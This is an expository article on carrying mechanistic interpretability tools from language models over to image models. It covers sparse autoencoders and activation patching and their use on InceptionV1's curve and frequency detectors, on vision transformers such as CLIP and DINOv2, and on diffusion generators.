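# Language-model interpretability methods applied to vision transformers and image generators

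## Image models and the interpretability methods applied to them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers measure the quantities that a trained network computes between input and output, and change some of them to see the effect. The field took its modern form around 2020, in studies of a network that classifies photographs. Most of the work then moved to language models, where researchers built new tools, and from 2023 some groups applied those tools to image models. By then, many image models used the transformer, the architecture behind language models, and some generated pictures instead of labelling them.

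A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The results are the layer's activations, and a neuron is one coordinate of them. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Engineers choose the loss and the layout of the layers but not what each neuron represents, which researchers have to work out afterwards.

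### InceptionV1 and the problem of polysemantic neurons

The work of 2020 concerned InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier for the photographs of ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. The activations of each layer form a grid, with one vector for each position in the image, and every entry of that vector belongs to a channel. The next layer computes each of its channels from a small window of the grid, with the same weights at every position:

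$$a_c(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c+\sum_{k}\sum_{\delta} w_{c,k}(\delta)\,h_k(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $h_k(p+\delta)$ is channel $k$ of the previous layer at offset $\delta$ from position $p$. A neuron in an early layer therefore depends only on a small region of the picture, and a pattern has the same effect wherever it appears.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features, meaning directions in a layer's activations, are the basic units of a network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, subgraphs that carry out recognisable algorithms. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They said they had only anecdotal evidence for universality, as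 a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, recurred in several convolutional networks. Their evidence for circuits was more concrete, because in a convolutional network the weights between two channels form a small picture that a person can inspect. For example, one channel in a middle layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars by combining window detectors at the top of its receptive field with wheel detectors at the bottom.

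The obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

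Olah and colleagues' explanation came from following the car detector one layer further. The next layer has no pure car neuron. It spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They called this superposition, and the hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Write a layer's activation vector as

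$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i \phi_i, \qquad h \in \mathbb{R}^d,\quad m \gg d,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the present input. Projecting $h$ onto one direction gives

$$\phi_j^\top h = \alpha_j + \sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_i\,\phi_i^\top\phi_j .$$

The second term is interference from the other features. It would be zero if all the feature directions were orthogonal, but a $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ orthogonal directions. It can hold exponentially many nearly orthogonal ones, and their interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same window, so the network loses little by storing them in the same neurons.

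*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks in which superposition demonstrably occurs, predicts that the rarer a feature is, the more likely a network is to store it in superposition. The paper cites InceptionV1 in support, since its later layers contain more polysemantic neurons and also detect rarer things (a floppy ear is less common than an edge). In large models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so finding them does not prove superposition.

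By then attention had shifted to text. Researchers traced circuits in small language models, and from 2023 they used sparse autoencoders to extract separate features from polysemantic activations. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 this worked on models with billions of parameters. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, saw an opportunity to return to the original project with better tools. Others applied the tools to newer image models; the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) mentions Palit and colleagues' use of activation patching outside language models. Progress was slower than with text, and *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) attributed this partly to a shortage of software and pretrained components.

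### Vision transformers, CLIP and DINO

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a language-model architecture to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. A $224 \times 224$ image with $16 \times 16$ patches gives $N = 196$. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called the patch token, and the model adds a second learned vector to mark the patch's position. The model also adds a token called CLS, which corresponds to no part of the image and whose final value serves as a summary of the whole, bringing the total in this example to 197 tokens.

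Every layer then updates all tokens in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)).$$

LN is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The attention step moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes from every token a query, a key and a value, and collects these in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$; its output is

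$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V .$$

A token thus receives a weighted average of all the values, with most weight on tokens whose keys match its query. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. It maps the token's vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's vector. Because this running total, called the residual stream, is a sum, a researcher can split a token's final value into one contribution from each attention head and each MLP. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has 86 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents each token as 768 numbers.

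InceptionV1's convolutional layers have locality built in, whereas in a vision transformer any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. Apart from the division of the image into square patches, a vision transformer has to learn the two-dimensional layout of images from data. How strongly one patch influences another also depends on the image, through $Q$ and $K$, so researchers cannot read these connections from the weights alone, the way Olah and colleagues read those of the car detector.

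Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their model on labelled images. Most of the vision transformers that interpretability researchers study come from two other kinds of training. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from 400 million images with accompanying texts collected from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks side by side, an image encoder (a convolutional network in some versions, a vision transformer in others) and a text encoder. Each ends in a vector of the same length. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. Training minimises

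$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale. The loss is low when every image is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and every text closer to its own image. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involves about a billion comparisons. The result can classify pictures without further training: one encodes a phrase for each category and picks the phrase nearest to the image.

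*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, a method from Facebook AI Research that trains on images without text or labels. DINO cuts several crops from each picture and gives them to two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student receives all the crops and the teacher only the two large ones. Training minimises $-\sum_k P_t^{(k)}\log P_s^{(k)}$, which moves the student's output distribution $P_s$ for one crop towards the teacher's distribution $P_t$ for another. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. Both networks could keep this loss low by producing the same output for every picture, so DINO subtracts the average from the teacher's output and sharpens its peaks.

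A vision transformer's training objective affects what its attention maps show. In DINO models, the attention of the CLS token follows the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that object masks made from such attention maps had a 45.9 per cent overlap with the true outlines for a DINO model, and 27.3 per cent for a vision transformer trained with labels on the same data. Since the two models differed in training objective but not in architecture or data, a finding about one vision transformer need not hold for another.

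### Text-to-image diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise, over and over. For training, engineers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the time step $t$ grows, so $x_t$ goes from a clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and a text prompt $y$, and is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$. Its loss is $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tau(y))\|^2$, where $\tau$ is a text encoder that turns the prompt into one vector per token. To make a new picture, the process starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted noise at each step, over a few dozen to a thousand steps.

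Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this affordable by working on compressed images, and Stable Diffusion grew out of their design. In a typical setting a separate network squeezes a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers than before, and another network expands the finished grid into pixels. The noise predictor in between is a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which queries come from the image and keys and values from the text:

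$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's activations on the compressed, noisy image $z_t$. Each position in the image receives a weighted mixture of the prompt's tokens, whose vectors stay the same across all layers and steps. The text therefore enters the U-Net at a few easily identified points, where a researcher can look for what the model associates with a word.

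Newer generators have given up this arrangement. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer that works on patches of the compressed image. This produced better images, though their models took category labels as input rather than sentences. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced a version that takes text, the multimodal diffusion transformer, and trained models with up to eight billion parameters. FLUX, a generator from the company Black Forest Labs, has the same kind of architecture. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), FLUX puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and applies attention to all of them in every layer. Information flows both ways between text and image, so the vector for a word changes as the image forms.

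### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the features are there but hidden in combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to recover them. Researchers leave the model under study unchanged, record its activations $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$ at one place on many inputs, and train an encoder and a decoder on those records:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

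The code $z$ is longer than $x$. Barez and colleagues give expansion factors between 2 and 16 as usual for language models. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one candidate feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's strength. Training minimises

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards a faithful reconstruction. The second, the sum of all feature strengths, pushes most of them to zero. It would be better to penalise the number of active features directly (its average is the L0 of an SAE), but a count gives no useful gradient for training. Researchers often fix the length of the decoder columns at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the columns to match.

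A case with two neurons and three features shows the mechanism. Let the directions be

$$d_{\text{car}}=(1,\;0),\qquad d_{\text{dog}}=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad d_{\text{grass}}=(-0.5,\;-0.87),$$

spread evenly around a circle, and let the encoder use the same three directions with no bias. Neither neuron has a single meaning: the first is positive for cars and negative for both dogs and grass. Now a patch showing a car produces $x=(1.9,\;0.2)$. Its products with the three directions are 1.9, −0.78 and −1.12. ReLU removes the negative values, so $z=(1.9,\,0,\,0)$ and the reconstruction is $(1.9,\;0)$. One feature is active, it is the right one, and the squared error is only $0.2^2=0.04$.

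With $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is 0.19 and the total loss is 0.23. If the encoder gave a car strength of 1.85 instead, the error would rise to 0.0425, but the penalty would fall to 0.185 and the total to 0.2275. Training therefore favours the understated value, a known fault of the L1 penalty called shrinkage. The TopK SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest entries of the code and setting the rest to zero. A larger problem appears when car and dog occur together at strength one. Then $x=(0.5,\;0.87)$, both features come out at about 0.5, and the SAE rebuilds half of the activation. The method depends on features being rare enough that they seldom occur together.

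Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They also replace $x$ with $\hat x$ inside the model and measure how much its performance drops. Neither test establishes whether the dictionary is the one the network uses. Barez and colleagues list known failures, including duplicate features and dictionaries that differ between training runs. An SAE describes activations at only one place in the network. A transcoder applies the same idea to an MLP's computation, predicting the layer's output from its input. An attribution graph links such features across layers for a single input.

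### Activation patching and attribution patching

An SAE feature can be present without having any effect, so researchers intervene on a model to find out which parts matter for an output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define the basic technique as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in another. In a third run, the experimenter repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two cases.

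Let $x_A$ be the source input, $x_B$ the target input, $a$ the chosen activation and $M$ a measure of the output, for instance the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta_a = M\big(x_B;\ a \leftarrow a(x_A)\big)-M(x_B).$$

Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing as another name for activation patching. In work on image generators, it usually refers to a variant in which the experimenter corrupts the input and restores single components from a clean run.

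Each activation needs a run of its own, and that adds up. A vision transformer with 12 layers and 197 tokens has 2,364 combinations of layer and token, before one looks at separate attention heads. Attribution patching, which Joseph and colleagues describe as a faster alternative based on gradients, replaces the extra runs with a linear estimate:

$$\Delta_a \approx \big(a(x_A)-a(x_B)\big)\cdot\nabla_a M(x_B).$$

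The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how fast the output measure changes when $a$ changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for all activations at once. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching each activation. The estimate can be inaccurate when the change in activation is large. If an activation is 1 in the target run and 3 in the source run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. But if the output stops responding once the activation passes 2, the true effect is 0.4. It is therefore prudent to use the estimate to find candidates and to confirm the important ones with real patches.

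### What changes when the input is an image

These formulas are not specific to words, but much of the practice around them was developed for text. Joseph and colleagues argue that the differences between language and vision call for tools made for vision.

Clean pairs of inputs for activation patching are easier to make from text than from images. Because text is discrete, an experimenter can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. A photograph has no equally natural smallest change because pixels are continuous. Adding noise, blurring a region or inserting another object alters many values at once, and the resulting picture may resemble nothing in the training data. An effect measured this way may come from the damage to the image rather than the removal of the original object.

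Language models also have a vocabulary for both input and output. A researcher can multiply an activation from the middle of the network by the output matrix to see which next words score highest. Vision transformers have no fixed vocabulary of image patches, and their outputs differ between models. A classifier outputs scores for fixed categories, CLIP outputs a vector that can be compared with phrases, and DINO's output has no names attached. A person or another model therefore usually describes an image model's features by looking at the pictures that activate them, which is less exact than reading a list of words.

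The name of a landmark takes up a few tokens in a language model, but a dog in the foreground of an image may cover dozens of patches, with no single patch containing the whole dog. Using patches 8 pixels wide instead of 16 brings an image to 785 tokens. Activation patching on a single token may have no effect because neighbouring tokens carry the same information. The CLS token collects information from the whole image, and Joseph and colleagues found that its activations have different statistics from those of the patch tokens. An SAE trained on one kind of token may therefore work poorly on the other.

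Attention in a vision transformer runs in both directions, so a change to one patch can reach all the others after a single layer. In a GPT-style language model, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Changing a word therefore doesn't affect anything to its left, and an experimenter can follow the information as it moves forward through the sentence. The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues is an encoder with global attention, although Joseph and colleagues call both vision and language transformers "decoder-only".

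The output measure $M$ has to fit what an image model does, since image models do not predict the next token. For CLIP, $M$ can be the similarity between an image and a phrase. A diffusion model's network directly outputs a prediction of noise, and the image appears only after many passes through the same weights. An experimenter who patches a component of a diffusion model therefore has to choose which steps to patch and how to judge the finished image.

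## Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1, the original circuits network

The first five layers of InceptionV1 (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) were a natural place to try sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on images, because the Distill researchers had already sorted the 1,056 neurons in these layers into families. Researchers can therefore compare an SAE's features with neurons whose behaviour is known in detail. A mixed layer runs convolutions with different window sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs into one activation vector.

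### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

The best-studied neurons are the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in a limited range of orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves and not something that accompanies them. For example, adjusting the pixels of random noise to raise one neuron's activation always produced a picture of curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector's activation fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose.

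They also drew artificial curves, which let them vary orientation, radius and colour separately. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. A radial tuning curve plots such results on a circle, with the drawn curve's orientation as the angle and the activation as the distance from the centre. Each neuron appears as a petal, and the petals of mixed3b cover most of the circle, leaving two large gaps at the top. The researchers attributed these gaps partly to "double curve" neurons in the same layer, which respond to curves in two very different orientations.

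The results on photographs were less clear. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing how strongly each activated one curve detector. The crops with the strongest activations contained curves, but strong activations are rare. The neuron is active at about 11 per cent of positions, usually weakly. Clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its total activation, and the researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. "Curve detector" therefore describes the neuron's strong activations better than its weak ones.

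The other arguments are based on the network's weights. The network assembles edges into lines and small curves, and these into larger curves. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, and the positive weights in the grid form an arc. The later detector activates when short pieces of curve lie along that arc. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative there. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed that this pattern rotates with the detector's orientation, although they chose four detectors with especially clean weights as examples.

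In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to this account. Its neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually good evidence for a circuit, since a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. The experiment does not show what the many smaller weights do, which Olah and colleagues said they did not understand.

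*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described a family of neurons that nobody had predicted, unlike curve detectors, which one might have guessed a vision system would contain. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and smooth texture on the other, such as where a hummingbird's head feathers meet a blurred background. All of them draw on the same two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one for high and one for low spatial frequency, with the positive and negative weights arranged differently for each orientation. The network mainly uses them to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from this family, eight take part in boundary detection, and these mostly ignore which side has the fine texture.

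Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined. The models they listed were all convolutional, which left open whether transformers also have curve detectors.

### What sparse autoencoders found in the early layers

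Gorton trained SAEs on all five layers for a paper at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had neurons for conv2d0, four times as many for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b. Training used activations from ten positions in each ImageNet picture and continued until it had covered 5 billion activation vectors. Gorton also found that the copy of InceptionV1 in the software library Lucent handled one normalisation step differently from the original, which changed the model's behaviour significantly, and corrected this before training the SAEs.

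To save computing time, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations, since most positions in a photograph, such as those on a plain background, produce small activations. For the same reason, Gorton trained on only one branch in each of the two mixed layers, the one with 3×3 windows in mixed3a and the one with 5×5 windows in mixed3b, where most curve detectors are. Gorton assumed that each feature would be in the branch whose window size suited it best.

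The SAEs contain interpretable features that correspond to no single neuron. One feature in conv2d1 responds to gradients of brightness. The Distill researchers had been unable to classify neuron 44, which contributes most to this feature. The SAE divides that neuron's activity among brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrasts and edge-like patterns. In mixed3b, a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side separates into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Gorton looked at images from ten evenly spaced levels of activation, because a feature's few strongest examples can be misleading.

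The second result gave the paper its title. Gorton repeated the experiment with drawn curves and found features that closely match the known curve neurons, and others tuned to orientations in the gaps between them. The network evidently represents those orientations in combinations of neurons.

Gorton's third result concerns neuron 359 of mixed3b, one of the double curve detectors. The SAE resolved it mainly into three features: a curve in one orientation, a curve in the other, and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a fault of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger values of the L1 coefficient $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose. Shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have lowered all three. But a larger $\lambda$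 also favors describing a curve with one feature rather than two, whatever the network does. The trend fits Gorton's interpretation, but it comes from three SAEs and one neuron.

The other results are also examples. Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and thought the examples were representative, but did not try to defend that systematically. The paper does not report how many features in a random sample make sense. Its evidence also covers only what activates the features. The Distill researchers had traced curve neurons back through the weights and rebuilt them, but Gorton did not trace how the network computes the new curve features or test how removing them affects its classifications.

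### Features spread across branches

In an appendix, Gorton presents evidence against the assumption behind the single-branch SAEs. The Distill researchers had observed that branches specialise, with curve and boundary neurons concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Gorton trained an SAE on the whole layer and measured how much of each feature's positive weight fell on neurons in that branch. No feature had more than about 80 per cent of its weight there, some had almost none, and many were spread over several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the earlier observation held for them. Gorton concluded that the published features remain valid but that an SAE trained on one branch misses features spread across several.

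*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studies branch specialization in the middle of the network, layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using SAEs trained on whole layers from the start. Many features in ordinary SAEs tend never to activate. Bozoukov therefore used TopK SAEs with 32 active features, 16 times as many features as neurons, and an encoder that shared its weights with the decoder. Each SAE was trained on about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten positions with the largest activations in each image.

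In four of the five layers, the 5×5 branch contributed most to features for animals, while in mixed4a it handled complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b the animal features mainly concerned pose or position in the image, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they concerned particular species. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

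The specialisation is only partial. Bozoukov counts the animal-face feature as specialised with around 40 per cent of its norm in the 5×5 branch, and most animal features in mixed4d have between 40 and 60 per cent there. About half of each feature therefore lies in other branches, and a researcher who studies one branch alone will see many features only in part. Bozoukov also presents selected examples rather than a full catalogue, and animal features are likely to be common in every branch because ImageNet has so many animal categories. It is safer to conclude that branches differ in their mixture of features.

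### Rotated copies and the curve manifold

The Distill researchers recognised by eye that the ten curve detectors are rotated versions of one another. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), a modified SAE finds such relations during training. It uses 32 versions of every image, made from 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and their mirror images. The encoder receives the activation $a(I)$ for the original image only, but the decoder has to predict the activations for all 32 versions:

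$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,a(I)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat a(gI)=W_d^{(g)}f+b_d^{(g)}\quad\text{for each transformation } g.$$

Every feature has 32 decoder directions, one for each way of rotating or flipping the picture. If two directions are nearly the same, the feature does not distinguish between those two versions of the picture. In mixed3b, Gorton found that the directions of a curve feature match again only after a full turn, and those of a line feature after half a turn. This agrees with geometry, since half a turn leaves a line unchanged but makes a curve bend the other way.

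The method also grouped features into families resembling those of the Distill researchers, and Gorton reports clearer boundaries between families than with a standard SAE. However, Gorton measured similarity differently for the two methods, so some of the clearer grouping may come from the measure. For the new method, Gorton compared two features after rotating or flipping one of them to the best match. For the standard SAE, Gorton used plain cosine similarity, under which two curve features oriented at right angles can look unrelated.

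Orientation varies continuously, which complicates the idea of a missing curve detector. If the network represents orientation as a continuous ring of activations (a manifold), an SAE has to divide the ring among separate features, and the number of features may depend on the SAE. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines why. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius one and the SAE has four features, pointing up, down, left and right. A point at 45 degrees then needs two features, each at strength 0.71, for an L1 penalty of $1.41\lambda$. With eight evenly spaced features, one points directly at it and the penalty falls to $\lambda$. Adding more features keeps lowering the loss, at least for a while, even though there is still just one circle.

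Features spent on common manifolds are not available for rarer things. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature of the network occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE assigns $n$ features to it. If $\beta<\alpha$, the number of distinct network features that an SAE of size $N$ discovers grows as

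$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for instance, the exponent is 0.7, and an SAE ten times larger discovers only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs scale this way. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when points on the manifold also varied in strength, as activations in real networks do. The SAE then stopped benefiting from additional features after about two per dimension.

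They also trained an SAE with 7,680 features on mixed3b and measured how close each feature's direction was to that of its nearest neighbour. A meaningful fraction were almost parallel, more than in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2. This could happen if the SAE split manifolds into many closely spaced features, but also if it learned duplicate features, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent. The two networks' SAEs were also of different types, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between images and text.

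*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) provides more direct evidence. It replaces the single directions of an SAE with blocks of several directions. The method keeps the few blocks with the largest norms and lets the numbers inside each active block take any value, positive or negative. A block can therefore represent a position on a curved surface, whereas an SAE feature represents only a strength. On artificial data made by adding up known manifolds, the blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each manifold, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. However, this data fit the method's underlying assumption.

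In InceptionV1, a single block was active for curves of every orientation, where the neurons and Gorton's SAE features each covered a narrow wedge. Fel and colleagues had given it 16 dimensions and examined how it used them. As a drawn curve turns through an angle $\theta$, the block's contribution to the activation traces a closed loop, which they split into harmonics:

$$m(\theta)\approx m_0+\sum_{\omega=1}^{3}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

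The first harmonic, which repeats only after a full turn, carries 59 per cent of the variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees and carries 18 per cent, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and carries 12 per cent. Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain the old observation that some families of orientation-sensitive neurons in InceptionV1 respond the same way after half a turn. They conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the SAE rather than a property of the network.

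The harmonics are weaker evidence than the single block. Any smooth closed loop can be split into harmonics, and a ring of ordinary neurons with broad, evenly spaced tuning curves would also have most of its variance in the lowest ones. Fel and colleagues found the spectrum far from random, but that does not establish that later layers compute with harmonics. A curve manifold also does not invalidate the circuits described in 2020. A neuron in the next layer still takes a weighted sum of activations, which amounts to projecting them onto one direction within the block, so the arcs of positive weights can still be interpreted as before.

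Gorton's additional curve features are good evidence that InceptionV1 represents orientations for which it has no dedicated neuron. But if the network represents orientation continuously, there is no fixed set of curve detectors to complete, and a larger SAE could have produced more.

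## Looking for InceptionV1's features and circuits in vision transformers

Olah and colleagues wrote that to test universality properly, researchers would have to find the same features across several layers of several models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated activations would not be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector are active on largely the same photographs.

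Early comparisons with transformers fell well short of this. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) reports neurons for object contours, object parts and colours that match across a convolutional classifier, a vision transformer trained with DINO and several image generators. The matched neurons respond to similar things, but the models may compute those responses in different ways. *AttentionViz* (2023) reports that, in tests with artificial colour and brightness gradients, one attention head of a vision transformer grouped grey patches by brightness and another grouped coloured patches by hue.

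In contrast, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that edges and lines were obvious in the first-block activations of convolutional networks but hard to see in those of ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches). However, the researchers enlarged the transformer's input from 224 to 1,792 pixels wide to obtain maps of equal size. Each patch therefore covered only two by two pixels of the image at its normal size, which leaves little room for a line.

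Kim, Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University ran the most direct retest in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They looked for curve detectors in three vision transformers and traced how earlier features contribute to them.

### 6,600 labelled features

The three models have similar architectures but different training. They are a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images, CLIP's ViT-B/16, and DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Kim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, using all tokens from ImageNet images. They tried a range of dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, and kept SAEs that left less than 15 per cent of the activations' variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features to meet this threshold, although the last two layers needed fewer.

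Kim and colleagues then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in all, and checked one another's labels. Whole images, which researchers usually use to interpret vision features, help little in early layers, where a feature may be active in a single patch. The team therefore also displayed the patches that activated each feature most strongly, and found that many early features that had seemed meaningless were consistent at that scale.

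To compare SAE features with neurons, Kim and colleagues drew 640 visualisations per layer at random from both and hid which was which. They and 16 students with no special knowledge of the field then rated whether each one was interpretable, with yes scored as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0. The students spent about two hours each. Both the researchers and the students rated SAE features clearly above neurons in every layer. This is better evidence than Gorton's selected examples from InceptionV1, because a random sample can include uninterpretable features.

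The ratings reflect only strong activations, a limitation also seen in work on InceptionV1's curve neurons. Because of attention, after a few layers the patch where a feature is active may not contain whatever activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at top-activating images or tokens works only for features localised in the image.

In all three models, the labels progress from colours and lines in early layers to objects and other semantic concepts in late ones. Raters found the middle layers hardest. Some features there respond to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points, which are hard to recognise from a set of patches.

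### Curves, corners and positions

Kim and colleagues tested the curve detectors by repeating the Distill researchers' experiment with drawn curves. They made images in which every patch contained a curve, varied the angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Every curve detector in the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all the angles.

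This is good evidence that the ViT has features tuned to the orientation of curves, but they may not be the same features as in InceptionV1. The curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Across a 16-pixel-wide patch, such a curve departs from a straight line by only about half a pixel, so a feature that recognises a curve within one patch must respond to much tighter bends. Full coverage of the angles also does not show that the ViT has a fixed set of detectors, because an SAE would produce the same coverage from a continuous ring like the one Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

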